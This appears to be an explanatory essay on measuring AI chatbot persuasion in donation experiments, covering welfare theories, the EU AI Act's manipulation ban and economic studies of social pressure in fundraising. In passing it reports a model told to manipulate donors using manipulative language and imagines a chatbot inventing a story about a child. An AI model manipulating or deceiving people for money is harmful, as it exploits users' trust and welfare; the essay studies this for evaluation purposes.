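A useful trial would assign people at random before they decided whether to talk to the chatbot. A charity could show a chatbot to a random half of its website's visitors and the usual donation page to the rest, then compare what each half gave, including people who closed the window at once. The charity would also need to track donations long enough to count cancelled direct debits and later gifts, and subtract the cost of the chatbot.

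Even an accurate total from a charity or a software company is no substitute for this, because it includes gifts people would have made anyway.

The closest comparison with fieldwork concerns petition signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other randomised experiments on petitions, including field studies, and found that their own chatbots had effects similar to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages. They note that the studies varied considerably. Their participants were also paid for their attention, unlike people approached on the street.

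Some evidence links gifts in an experiment to behaviour elsewhere. Carlsson and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Benz and Meier that compared what the same university students gave in a laboratory and in an ordinary appeal. The students were more generous in the laboratory, and some who had given nothing in the ordinary appeal gave substantial amounts there. But gifts in the two settings were positively correlated. Laboratory gifts were therefore a poor guide to how much the students would give in an ordinary appeal, but a better guide to which students would give more.

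### Rankings and forecasts

Comparing persuaders avoids many of the problems of comparing persuasion with a neutral chat. People who talked to Opus and people who talked to the canvassers had the same unearned £1, the same reasons to trust the study and the same pay for listening. Both groups also heard an appeal for the same charity, so they probably had similar ideas about what the researchers wanted. The AI's 14.7-point lead is therefore more reliable than either persuader's effect alone. If anything, the ceiling makes the lead look smaller, because it restricts the stronger persuader more.

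The ranking holds only for the conditions both sides shared. For example, the conversations were typed, and participants were not told which persuader was a machine. An experiment can also rank two prompts or two models for the same chatbot, which is often the comparison a developer wants. Fewer conditions are likely to favour one side in that kind of experiment.

Studies of gifts worth pence can't show how well chatbots would elicit larger ones. A person can give away 80p of an unexpected pound without checking a bank balance or consulting a partner, but is more likely to do both when asked for £200. The studies also leave open whether chatbots can elicit repeated gifts, since the only follow-up tested a single conversation rather than a continuing relationship with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues list large and recurring donations among the outcomes for which AI's persuasiveness may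 differ.

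## Does giving money away count as a harm to the giver?

Giving money away can harm the giver, but having 40p less isn't a harm in itself, or every purchase would be one. Whether a gift harms the giver depends on what they would otherwise have done with the money and on what makes a person's life go well. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well, so a gift as small as those in the chatbot studies can count as a slight loss on some views and a slight gain on others.

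### Worse off than what?

On the comparative account of harm, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Suppose Tom has a £1 study bonus, and a chatbot persuades him to give 40p of it to Save the Children. Without the conversation, he would have put the 40p towards a chocolate bar. The conversation harmed Tom if his life goes worse with the gift than it would have gone with the chocolate. If instead he would have given the 40p anyway, the gift is no evidence that the conversation harmed him.

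Whether the gift harmed Tom depends on what he would otherwise have done with the money, not on the best thing he could have done with it. In *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, by contrast, the philosopher Chris Heathwood (2011) counts an act as self-sacrifice only if it leaves the person worse off than they could have been. If Tom could have used the 40p to make up a bus fare, but would have put it towards a losing lottery ticket, his gift could be a self-sacrifice without being a harm.

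Heathwood also considers someone who would feel so guilty about not donating that donating leaves them better off, and concludes that this person sacrifices nothing. In a chatbot study, the chatbot may have caused the guilt. Giving may then be Tom's best option once the conversation has started, although he would have been better off if he had not been asked. Another person might feel just as guilty and still refuse. The conversation could harm that person more than it harms Tom, but the researchers would record a donation of zero.

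### The same 40p under three theories

According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not pain. To judge Tom's gift, a hedonist compares the few minutes of pleasure Tom would have got from chocolate with whatever he feels about giving, which might be satisfaction, irritation or nothing much. The children's pleasure affects Tom's welfare only if it changes how he feels, so if he never found out what happened to his gift, it would be equally good for him whether it saved a life or got lost in the post.

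On desire theories, welfare consists in getting what one wants. Tom gave because he wanted to help more than he wanted the chocolate, so on the simplest version, the gift was good for him. If the chatbot misled him about the charity, however, the gift may not have been good for him, because what he wanted might have been quite different from what he got.

On an objective theory, some things are good for a person whether or not they enjoy or want them. Knowledge and achievement are common candidates. Money usually isn't, since it is only a means to other goods, and 40p buys little of them. If acting generously is good for a person in this sense, Tom is probably better off overall. If it isn't, he has lost a trivial amount of spending power and perhaps learned something about child poverty. The result depends almost entirely on which things count as good, and supporters of objective theories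 disagree about that.

Tom's gift is not a serious harm to him under any of the three theories, and it might be a benefit under each. But if he gave away much more, such as his rent money, he could lose his home, which would be bad for him under any plausible theory unless something very good came of it.

### Overvold's problem

The desire theory has a particular difficulty with gifts. Mark Overvold set it out in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice* (1980), where his target was the view that a person's self-interest is whatever they would most want to do, all things considered, if they had complete information. Applied to Tom, the argument goes like this:

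1. Tom gives voluntarily, so giving is what he most wants to do.
2. He already knows all the relevant facts, so more information wouldn't change what he wants.
3. According to the theory, what a fully informed person most wants to do is in that person's self-interest.
4. Giving is therefore in Tom's self-interest, and he has sacrificed nothing.

The argument doesn't depend on the amount given. Overvold's example is a father who isn't rich but wants above all to send his four sons to an expensive college. He ends his life, disguising the death as an accident, so that his life insurance will pay for it. This is plainly a sacrifice, but the theory implies that the father did what was best for himself. It implies the same about every informed and voluntary act, so nobody could knowingly sacrifice their own interests.

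Overvold uses "want" broadly to cover any motive, including the wish to do one's duty. This is his reply to the objection that people sometimes act from duty, against what they want. He also notes that people normally reserve the term "self-sacrifice" for very great losses. People wouldn't use the term for a loss of 40p, but the same logic applies.

If the theory were right, a chatbot could never harm fully informed people by persuading them to donate, however much they gave. For example, an honest chatbot that talked a fully informed pensioner into giving away her life savings would have done her no harm, even if she spent her last years cold and hungry. That is very hard to believe, so anyone who wants to judge donations by the donor's desires needs a better version of the theory.

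### Which desires count?

Overvold's solution is to count only desires for things that couldn't happen unless the person existed at the time. Tom's desire to eat chocolate counts because he has to be there to eat it, but his desire that sick children recover doesn't, because they could recover without him. With that desire set aside, giving the money away becomes a small loss for Tom.

However, the result of Overvold's test depends heavily on how one describes the desire. If Tom wants to be the one who helps, he must exist for that to happen, so the desire counts and the gift is again good for him. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, repeats a similar objection about the desire to do one's duty. This desire passes the test even when doing one's duty greatly harms the person.

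The restriction also seems to leave out too much. Heathwood points out that people want their children to succeed and their team to win, and that their lives seem to go better in some respect when these things happen. Richard Brandt, who had once held the view that Overvold attacked, came to agree that some desires must be left out. But in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, he found Overvold's way of excluding them counterintuitive and rejected desire theories altogether.

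Barrett's own proposal is to ask for whose sake a person wants something. A father might want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own, and her winning satisfies a desire that counts towards his welfare only if he wants it for his own sake. If Tom gives purely for the children's sake, their recovery adds nothing to his welfare and he has lost the chocolate, but if he gives because he wants to think of himself as generous, the gift may be good for him.

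This account of sacrifice is sensible, but it is awkward for anyone who treats donations as harm, because it implies that the less selfish a gift is, the more clearly it counts as a loss to the giver. A chatbot that appealed only to concern for children would count as more harmful than one that flattered its donors, even if both raised the same amount.

Heathwood counts all of a person's desires. He ranks possible lives by adding up how far each would satisfy or frustrate the desires the person would have while living it, not by what the person wants at the moment of choosing. The father in Overvold's example would have got over his disappointment about the college and had many more years of getting things he wanted. He preferred the shorter life, but the longer one would have been better for him, so he made a real sacrifice.

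On this view, what Tom wants later matters as much as what he wants when he gives. If he is 40p short of his bus fare that evening, his frustration on the walk home counts against the gift, while any lasting gladness at having helped counts in its favour. The pensioner's cold and hungry years count too, so the view gives the right answer in her case.

The view is harder to apply when persuasion creates the desire that the gift satisfies. Without the conversation, Tom might never have thought about Save the Children that day, so keeping the money would not have frustrated any wish to help. Heathwood makes a similar point about Alice, who spends Friday night volunteering at a soup kitchen when she could have gone dancing. How good the dancing would have been for her depends on the desires she would have had at the disco, where she might hardly have thought about the soup kitchen.

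Tom's chatbot may therefore have given him a new desire and then satisfied it. If every satisfied desire improves a life, the chatbot benefited him, but so would an advertiser who made him crave a biscuit he had never heard of and then sold it to him. Heathwood doesn't claim that his simple version of the theory needs no refinement, and it seems to need some here. His is still the most useful of these replies for judging donations, because it directs attention to how the donor's life goes after the gift.

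### Does the charity's gain cancel the donor's loss?

A gain to the charity doesn't cancel a loss to the donor. Suppose the 40p was worth a little to Tom and far more to a sick child. The gift did more good than harm overall, but it could still have left Tom worse off. If the child's gain cancelled Tom's loss, then a thief who needed the money more than his victim did would not have harmed the victim. When we call a gift a sacrifice, we normally mean that the giver lost something and someone else gained.

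The child's recovery can also be good for Tom, if he wanted it for his own sake or if helping people is part of a good life. Giving may then not leave him worse off. Whether it does depends on Tom and on which theory of welfare is right, and the size of the child's gain isn't enough to determine the answer.

Harming someone is also different from wronging them. A chatbot that lies to get Tom's 40p wrongs him even if he enjoys giving. If the chatbot is honest and accepts his answer, it doesn't wrong him even if he ends up slightly worse off, because adults are entitled to accept a loss for someone else's benefit. Protecting Tom from every such loss would mean treating his concern for other people as a mistake.

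### Changing the recipient

In the table, Tom gives the same 40p each time, feels the same about it and doesn't find out what happened to the money.

| Recipient | Effect on Tom | Effect on other people |
|---|---|---|
| An effective charity | A small loss or gain, depending on the theory | They gain |
| A less effective charity, in place of a better one he would have given to | Much the same as without the conversation | They gain less than they would have |
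| A contested political cause | Probably good for him if he wants it to succeed | People disagree |
| An invented charity | He feels the same, but his wish to help fails | Nobody gets help |
| A fraudster | The same as for an invented charity | The fraudster gains, and a real charity may lose |

When the conversation leads Tom to give to the less effective charity, he is no poorer, because he would have given the money away anyway. The people the better charity would have helped are worse off than they would have been, so on the comparative account the conversation has harmed them. But by the same reasoning, Tom would harm them whenever he bought chocolate with money he would otherwise have given to that charity. Many people take this as a reason to distinguish harming someone from failing to help them.

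If a donor already opposed a rise in the state pension age, giving 40p to a political campaign against it serves something he wants. But if the chatbot changed his mind ten minutes before he gave, he may change it back by the morning and find he has funded a campaign he doesn't support. Whether the gift is bad for other people depends on whether the rise is a good idea, so a researcher who counted it as a harm to society would have to take a side on the pension age.

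Akbulut and colleagues barred participants from leaving the browser window so that nobody could look up their invented organisations. On a hedonist theory, giving to an invented organisation affects Tom no differently from giving to a real charity, at least until the debriefing. On a desire theory that counts his wish to help, giving to the invented one is worse for him because he didn't get what he wanted. It is also worse for him on an objective theory that counts achieving something for others as a good. The donation share doesn't reflect these differences, since it is 40 per cent in both cases.

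A fraudster wrongs Tom on any reasonable view, but the harm can be hard to explain on the comparative account. Suppose a second fraudster would have taken the same 40p an hour later. The first one left Tom no worse off than he would otherwise have been, but most people would say he still harmed Tom. Philosophers have long discussed such cases, which suggest that the comparative account needs some adjustment. They don't affect the ordinary donation studies, where participants would usually have kept the money if they hadn't donated it.

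### The threshold in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems, but only if they cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. The harm can be to "that person, another person or group of persons", not only to the user.

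The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, say that the ban applies only if a system meets all of these conditions. There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. The guidelines aren't binding, as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, but they show how the Commission interprets the law.

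An honest appeal for Tom's 40p wouldn't involve a banned technique, and although a dishonest one might, the loss would almost certainly be too small to count as significant harm under the AI Act. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory text, describes significant harms as "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on health or financial interests. The factors the Commission lists include how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Its examples of financial harm include fraudulent products and scams that cost older people their savings.

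A chatbot that manipulated a million people into giving 40p each would collect £400,000. It isn't entirely clear how the Commission would treat this. Under the guidelines, the number of people affected is relevant, and the recital mentions harms that accumulate over time. But the Commission also writes that the effects on individuals should always be material and significant, and that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban would therefore probably not cover a million tiny losses, but it would be much more likely to cover a chatbot that kept going back to one lonely person until their savings were gone.

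The words "another person" in the ban seem unlikely to cover people who lose out when a chatbot diverts a gift from a better charity. The Commission's examples of harm to others include violence and terrorism, which are very different from moving 40p between two lawful charities.

The guidelines also leave it unclear whether a good cause could excuse a large manipulated gift. The Commission describes a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and concludes that it is unlikely to cause significant harm because the benefits to users' health outweigh their temporary discomfort. In that example, the people who feel the discomfort also get the benefits. None of the Commission's examples of harmless manipulation involves weighing a stranger's gain against the user's loss. The article's test is whether someone suffers significant harm, so the more natural reading is that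 a charity's gain wouldn't excuse a ruinous gift.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the threshold for significant harm as high and partly subjective. It suggests, for example, that using automated profiling to target voters could have a significant effect on them without causing significant harm. On that reading, a chatbot could noticeably change which political causes people fund without falling under the ban.

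The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation still requires significant harm, according to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, a guide to the amended rules. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a separate ban, on AI-generated intimate images, took effect on 2 December 2026. A manipulative appeal for a small sum may still break other laws. EU consumer law, for instance, bans misleading and aggressive business practices without requiring significant harm, although it may not apply to every charity.

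### Should a small gift count as a sign of harm?

The best argument for counting small donations as a sign of harm is that a chatbot could have the same conversation on behalf of a charity or a fraudster. If it can get people to give away money they meant to keep, a criminal might use the same ability to take much more. Small donations are a safe way to test for that ability, and researchers can measure the amount given without deciding whether giving it was good for the donor.

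Akbulut and colleagues add that small harms to individuals may amount to large harms to society, which is one reason they measure outcomes well below the Act's threshold. It may be reasonable for a law with enormous fines to apply only to significant harm, but developers have good reason to look for earlier signs of harm when they test a model before release.

The main argument against counting donations as a harm is that a small gift may not harm the giver at all. A million gifts add up to a large harm only if the typical gift leaves the donor worse off, and if it leaves the donor slightly better off, they add up to a large benefit. Theories of welfare disagree about which is the case, and the answer can depend on who receives the money, even when the donation share stays the same.

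It is also uncertain how far the ability carries over from charities to other requests. A fraudster can pretend to represent Save the Children, so a chatbot that raises money for the real charity could probably do so for a fake one. But Tom gave partly because he cares about children, and his concern for them wouldn't help a chatbot sell him a bad investment. In the petition experiments, the extra action came mainly from people who already supported the cause.

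A developer that treated donations as harm could also make its model worse. The simplest way to improve the score would be to make the model less willing or able to explain why a charity deserves support, even when its explanation would be entirely true.

The argument against counting donations as a harm is stronger, but the argument for is a good reason to study them as a sign of influence. A better small-scale proxy for harm would be a gift the donor would want back on learning the truth, such as one to an invented charity or one based on a false claim. The loss would still be only 40p, but it would be much harder to argue that the donor had spent it well.

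## How could one tell whether a donor is worse off?

One way to tell whether a donor is worse off is to find out whether they would have given up money or effort to avoid being asked. Economists have tested this on doorsteps, outside a supermarket and in the laboratory. In each setting many people did so, including some who would otherwise have donated. None of the chatbot experiments described so far offered people that choice, although it would be easy to add.

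### Two gifts of 40p

A donor who cares only about what a charity achieves would be just as pleased if somebody else paid for it. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, considered other motives, including guilt, social pressure and warm glow, the satisfaction of giving itself. Warm glow makes a gift rather like a purchase, because the donor gets something for the money, whereas a donor who gives under social pressure only avoids an awkward moment.

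DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, put both kinds of motive into one model. Leaving aside gifts by post, it is:

utility = value of the money kept + value of giving − social pressure cost

*U*(*g*) = *u*(*W* − *g*) + *a* · *v*(*g*) − *s*(*g*)

Here *W* is the money a person starts with and *g* is the gift. *a* · *v*(*g*) is what the gift is worth to the giver, and *a* is larger for people who care more about the charity or get more enjoyment from giving to it. The social pressure cost, *s*(*g*), is the discomfort of giving less than the expected amount to someone who is asking. It is highest for people who give nothing, falls steadily as the gift grows, and reaches zero at the expected amount. People who never meet the fundraiser don't feel it.

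Suppose a chatbot asks Asha and Ben for 40p of a £1 bonus, and each can give either 40p or nothing. Asha gets 55p worth of satisfaction from giving, so she ends up with 60p in money and 55p in satisfaction, or £1.15. Ben gets no satisfaction from giving, but refusing would make him so uncomfortable that he would pay 50p to avoid it. He gives because that leaves him with 60p, while refusing would leave him with the equivalent of 50p. Both would have had £1 if the chatbot had never asked. The request therefore leaves Asha 15p better off and Ben 40p worse off, but researchers would record the same donation for both.

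The table adds Carol, who gets 25p worth of satisfaction from giving, and Dan, who gets none. For Asha, Carol and Dan, the discomfort of refusing is as bad as losing 20p.

| Person | Outcome of giving 40p | Outcome of refusing | Choice | Compared with never being asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | £1.15 | 80p | Gives | +15p |
| Ben | 60p | 50p | Gives | −40p |
| Carol | 85p | 80p | Gives | −15p |
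| Dan | 60p | 80p | Refuses | −20p |

Dan gives nothing but loses more than Carol. Ben loses most, but still less than the 50p he would have lost by refusing. No donor who understands the choice loses more by giving than they would by refusing, because otherwise they would refuse. So if researchers knew how unpleasant it is to say no to a chatbot, they would know the most that a well-informed donor could lose.

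Evren and Minardi (2011) suggest another way to tell the motives apart. People who give for the warm glow value being free to keep the money, even if they plan to give it away. Ben might well be relieved if the researchers just took 30p and spared him the conversation. Asha would probably feel they had taken something from her.

### The cost of a knock on the door

DellaVigna and colleagues tested their model in 2008 by sending fundraisers to 7,668 households in towns around Chicago. Some collected for La Rabida, a well-liked local children's hospital, and others for an out-of-state hurricane research centre that few residents knew. Some households had no warning, while others found a flyer on their doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. Some flyers also had a box that residents could tick if they didn't want to be disturbed.

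Without a flyer, about 41 per cent of households answered the door. The plain flyer reduced that share by roughly a tenth, and the flyer with the box reduced it by about a quarter. If people mostly enjoyed giving, the flyer should have increased it. The plain flyer made no difference to the number of donors, perhaps because keen givers who made sure to be home replaced reluctant ones who avoided the fundraiser. The flyer with the box reduced the number of donors by 28 per cent for the hospital and about 40 per cent for the hurricane centre, and nearly all the lost gifts were of $10 or less. Only one household in the experiment gave by post or online, so few of those who avoided the fundraiser can have been eager donors who merely disliked visitors.

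The evidence on lost gifts is weaker than the evidence on avoidance. The fall in donors to the hospital isn't statistically significant by itself, and it appears only after adjusting for who collected and when.

To express the discomfort of refusing in dollars, the team also had to know how hard people try to be at home for something worthwhile. They sent other visitors to offer people up to $10 for a short survey, and recorded how many more answered the door as the pay rose. Combining the two experiments, they estimated that refusing the hospital was as unpleasant as losing $3.75, and refusing the hurricane centre was as unpleasant as losing $1.44. About three quarters of households placed no value on giving to either.

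By these estimates, Ben is an extreme case. The model assumes that a $10 gift removes the pressure completely, and someone who cared nothing for the hospital would not pay $10 to escape $3.75 of discomfort. The reluctant donors are more like Carol, who cares a little but not enough to make the gift worthwhile. Pressure also led some willing donors to give more than they wanted to. About three quarters of the hospital's donors would have given something without any pressure, but only about half were better off for the visit.

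The average visit for the hospital left a household $1.10 worse off, including households where nobody answered. Most of that loss seems to have fallen on people who gave nothing. About 41 per cent of households answered the door and 7 per cent gave, so about 34 per cent answered and refused. At $3.75 each, they lost about $1.28 per household visited, which is more than the whole average loss. Donors must therefore have gained very roughly $2.50 each on average, even though about half of them lost. If the same is true of chatbots, a researcher who measures harm by donations will miss most of the people harmed, because they gave nothing.

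The table shows the model's estimates for the hospital, per household visited.

| Type of visit | Effect on household welfare | Money raised | Money raised after wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | −$1.10 | $0.72 | $0.24 |
| Flyer | −$0.95 | $0.86 | $0.25 |
| Flyer with opt-out box | −$0.56 | $0.81 | $0.29 |

Without a warning, each dollar left after wages would have to do about $4.50 worth of good to make up for what the households lost. The opt-out box halves the households' loss and, in the model, slightly increases what the hospital keeps. DellaVigna and colleagues conclude that the box could benefit both households and charities. But the donations they collected don't support this very well, because the box reduced gifts across the two charities by about 30 cents per household, although that result is only marginally significant.

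### Walking to another door

Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017), in *Avoiding the Ask*, studied avoidance at a supermarket near Boston. Over four days before Christmas in 2009, they placed Salvation Army bell ringers at one or both of the main doors. The ringers stayed silent and avoided eye contact half the time, and otherwise tried to make eye contact with each shopper, greeted them and said, "Please give today."

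With a ringer at one door, asking aloud raised the number of donors by 55 per cent and the money collected by 69 per cent. Hardly anyone avoided the ringers when they were silent, but when they asked aloud, about a third of shoppers avoided the first door if the other main door had no ringer, and about a quarter did if it had one.

Many of the avoiders must have used a side door near the recycling area. The researchers hadn't realised that it led into the shop, so they hadn't counted anyone there and had to infer its use from the missing traffic at the main doors. They returned in 2013 to count shoppers when there were no bell ringers, and found traffic steady enough that the timetable was unlikely to explain the drop. A later experiment in Alaska also found avoidance, though less of it, and none when it was bitterly cold.

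Andreoni and colleagues infer that most of the avoiders wouldn't have given even if asked, and stayed away so they wouldn't have to say no. If avoiders had mainly been generous people, asking aloud would hardly have raised so much more money.

The researchers valued the detour to the side door, about 70 feet, at 8 cents of a shopper's time. Someone who walked past the ringer presumably minded refusing less than losing 8 cents, and the researchers assumed an average of 4 cents. The average donor gave $1.20 when they could have refused with only 4 cents' worth of discomfort, so giving must have been worth at least $1.16 to them. On these figures, even a reluctant donor lost no more than about 4 cents.

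This is almost a hundred times less than the $3.75 it cost to refuse the hospital's fundraisers. The two studies used different methods, and the 4-cent figure is partly guesswork, but some of the gap is surely real, because a householder has to turn away a person at the door while a shopper can keep walking.

The cost of refusing a chatbot could lie anywhere in this range. Persuadees type the amount in private and can't see a disappointed face, but they may have spent ten minutes chatting with a persuader they liked. If refusing costs them 4p, honest persuasion can hardly hurt donors, however much money it raises, but if it costs 50p, much of the money could come from people like Ben.

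### A dollar to leave quietly

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, let people pay to get out of a gift they had already chosen. Forty students at Carnegie Mellon University each decided how to split $10 with an anonymous student in the same room. Before the recipients heard anything about it, the researchers made each of the forty a surprise offer. They could take $9 instead, and the recipient would get nothing and never know there had been a choice.

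Eleven of the 40 students took the $9, as did 9 of 21 in a repeat of the experiment. None of them should have if money were all that mattered, because a selfish student could keep the whole $10 and a generous one could keep $9 and give away $1. Across the two groups, 43 students had planned to give something, and 17 of them took the $9 instead.

Some people might take the $9 simply because a researcher offers it, or to be rid of a difficult decision. Dana and colleagues checked this with another 24 students, whose recipients would never learn where the money came from, whatever the students did. Only one took the $9, so the students who took it in the other groups were evidently paying to avoid letting down somebody who knew about the choice. But pressure wasn't the only reason people gave, since 13 of these 24 students chose to give anyway.

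The exit option can reveal a loss more clearly than a gain. Someone who would rather take $9 with no recipient than play the game would have liked $10 with no recipient even more, so the game left that person at least a dollar worse off than simply having the $10. A person who turns down the $9 may have gained from the game or lost less than a dollar. In the chatbot example, Ben, Carol and Dan would accept an offer of 90p, and only Asha would refuse it.

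### Does giving make people happier?

Donors' own reports of how they feel are more direct evidence, at least if welfare is a matter of feeling good. In a 2008 experiment, Dunn, Aknin and Norton gave money to 46 people and told them to spend it either on themselves or on someone else. Those who spent it on someone else were happier afterwards. *Prosocial spending encourages happiness* describes a close repeat with 133 people. The original analysis did not show a significant difference in the new data, but an additional analysis using a more direct measure of happiness did.

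Most studies of whether spending on others makes people happier had fewer than 100 people in each group. Aknin and colleagues therefore ran larger, preregistered replications, described in *Does spending money on others promote happiness?* (2020). They concluded that it does, but that the size of the effect depends on how one tests it. FORRT's replication database lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Spending Money on Others Promotes Happiness*.

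It is doubtful how far this applies to gifts that someone has asked for. In the 2008 experiment and its close repeat, the researchers told people whom to spend the money on. Nobody had to be persuaded or to refuse, so Ben's problem couldn't arise. Participants also couldn't keep the money, which is what most people in a chatbot study would otherwise do. The experiments are fair evidence that generosity can feel good, but they leave out the experience of being asked, which made people in Chicago stop answering their doors.

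A chatbot study could easily ask participants about their mood, then compare the answers of everyone who talked to the persuasive chatbot with those of everyone who had a neutral chat. This would also capture any discomfort among people who declined to donate.

People might be in a better mood because they enjoyed talking to the persuader, whatever they felt about the gift. To help separate the two effects, researchers could carry out a random half of the gifts, return the rest, and tell people what happened to theirs. A difference in mood between the two groups of donors would then show how they felt about the money going to charity. It would not capture any enjoyment of having offered the money, which both groups could feel.

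### Do donors want their money back?

Regret would be stronger evidence of harm than a brief change in mood, but the evidence on it here is thin and mixed. Andreoni and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory study in which people gave much more after exchanging messages with the recipient, and those who gave said they were happy they had. Among Dana and colleagues' students, 17 of the 43 who had decided to give dropped the gift within minutes when they could do so discreetly.

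The difference may be that the people in the earlier study had already given. Someone who can't get the money back has good reason to feel it was well spent, or at least to say so. People can also be sincerely glad they gave once and still go out of their way to avoid being asked again.

Letting donors undo a gift is therefore more informative than asking whether they regret it. The doorstep and laboratory experiments suggest three tests that researchers could add to a chatbot study: letting people pay to skip the conversation, letting donors change the gift later, and having donors decide again once they know all the facts.

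### Paying to skip the chatbot

Researchers could tell people that a chatbot is about to ask for part of their £1, and let them give up 10p to have a neutral chat instead. The neutral chat would have to last as long, or people might accept just to save ten minutes. Another group should get the same offer to swap one neutral chat for another, which would show how many people accept even when there is no request to avoid.

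By varying the price, the researchers could estimate how much each person expects to lose. If people predict their own feelings correctly, Carol would accept any offer above 85p and Ben any offer above 60p. Asha would turn down every offer and would pay up to 15p to have the conversation. Many people like Asha would be strong evidence that the chatbot benefits its donors. Dan would accept any offer above 80p, and his answer matters as much as the others'.

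A free opt-out, like the box on the Chicago flyers, would help to show where the extra money comes from. Suppose that persuasion adds 20p to the average gift when everyone has to talk to the chatbot, but only 8p when a random half of participants can skip it at no cost. Much of the extra money would then have come from people who preferred not to talk to the chatbot. In Chicago, opting out removed small gifts but not large ones. A study in which people give from a £1 bonus could not test for this pattern, because every gift would be small.

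People may be bad at predicting how they will feel about a kind of conversation they have never had. Researchers could address this by making the offer before a second conversation with the same chatbot, when people know what to expect. A harder problem is that the offer reveals the chatbot's aim, so the test isn't suitable for a chatbot that hides it.

### A later chance to change the gift

The researchers could hold the money for a day, then ask everyone to choose the amount again in private. People should be able to raise or lower it, and they should have to type in a figure, since many would otherwise leave the old one unchanged out of laziness. The control group needs the same chance, because people who gave without persuasion may change their minds too.

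This would test something different from the follow-up to the fundraising contest, in which people got a new pound months later. A person may not want to give again but still be content with the first gift.

Suppose that the gap between the persuasion group and the control group shrinks overnight from 21p to 5p. Most of the extra giving would then have depended on how donors felt at the time or on the persuader's presence. That would be a warning sign but not proof of harm, because donors might have forgotten good reasons for giving rather than recovered from pressure. A gap that stays at 21p would be weaker evidence of harm, but some donors might leave the gift alone only because taking money back from a charity feels mean, so the second decision would also be under pressure.

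It would be best not to announce the second decision in advance, because people may give more freely if they know they can change their minds. Andreoni's *Links to Publications* lists a 2021 paper with Marta Serra-Garcia on how revocable promises can increase charitable giving.

### Deciding again with all the facts

For the third test, the researchers would tell people whether their partner was a machine, what instructions it had, and which of its claims were false or unsupported, then let them decide again from the beginning. Another group would read a neutral text of the same length before deciding again, so that the difference between the groups would show the effect of the facts rather than of extra time to think.

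Donors might cut their gifts from 60p to 20p on learning that a chatbot had made up its story about a child. They would then have given 40p that they wouldn't choose to give knowing the truth, and it would be hard to argue that the chatbot had served their interests. If the donors leave their gifts unchanged after learning everything, the false story probably made little difference to their decision, though the chatbot still shouldn't have told it.

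Some donors may take their money back because they dislike AI, even if they think no less of the charity. This may be why disclosure made the fundraising letters tested by Niu and colleagues less effective. A researcher who told donors everything at once couldn't tell whether they were reacting to the AI or to learning that the charity does less than the chatbot claimed. Randomly assigning donors to groups and telling each group only one of these facts would separate the two reactions.

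### When the conversation changes what people want

The three tests can give different answers about the same person, because the chatbot may have changed what that person wants. Suppose that before the conversation Asha knows almost nothing about Save the Children, and expects 10p worth of satisfaction from giving 40p. She expects to end up with 70p if she gives and 80p if she refuses, so she would take 90p to skip the chatbot. Researchers make her talk to it anyway, and she learns what the charity does, gives 40p and gets 55p worth of satisfaction. The next day, she leaves the gift as it is. The conversation was going to leave her 20p worse off by her earlier preferences, but it left her 15p better off by her later ones.

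Economists who study giving face the same difficulty. DellaVigna and colleagues acknowledge that if people like giving when face to face with a fundraiser but not when they read a flyer, their method measures the welfare of the person reading the flyer. Andreoni and colleagues also distinguish two selves. In their account, a shopper in the car park plans what to give, knowing that a direct appeal from the bell ringer will arouse her empathy and lead her to give more than she planned. She avoids the bell ringer because she knows she would enjoy giving, much as a careful eater avoids chocolate cake.

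The planner is calmer and has the household budget in mind, but can still misjudge what will turn out well. People dread parties that they go on to enjoy, and put off exercise that they are later glad to have done. Asha's earlier self was calm mostly because she hadn't thought about the children. A rule that always favoured preferences from before the conversation would count every successful argument as a loss, even when the argument was true and useful.

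Accurate information is a good reason to favour the later preferences. If Asha values her gift because of what she correctly learned about the charity, she can judge the gift better after the conversation than before. If what she learned was false, the relevant preferences are those she has once she knows the truth.

Looking at what the donor knows won't settle every case, though. A chatbot might describe a hungry child so vividly that Asha gives, feels glad for an hour and wants the money back by morning, all without learning any new facts. Researchers could reasonably give more weight to the preference that lasts longer, but that is a judgement about what matters in her life, and they couldn't settle it by experiment.

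The tests are most useful when they agree. If a donor would have paid to skip the chatbot, takes the gift back the next day and still wants it back after learning all the facts, there is little reason to think the gift served that donor's own interests. If another donor would have paid to have the conversation and twice confirms the gift, only a very narrow view of welfare would count the missing 40p as a harm.

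## Can a donation figure distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion?

A donation figure can't show by itself whether a chatbot manipulated people or persuaded them honestly. In Google DeepMind's 2026 evaluation, 175 of 1,193 people donated after talking to a model told to manipulate them, and 174 of 1,192 donated when the same model was told not to deceive people. Yet the model used manipulative language more than three times as often when it was told to manipulate.

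Distinguishing manipulation from honest persuasion requires the conversation itself and an account of what manipulation is. Philosophers have proposed several accounts, which differ on whether ordinary fundraising counts as manipulation.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes manipulation as a way of getting people to do something they weren't initially inclined to do. Honest persuasion does this too, and a treatment effect measures this shared feature. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raises the harder question of what separates manipulation from other influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion.

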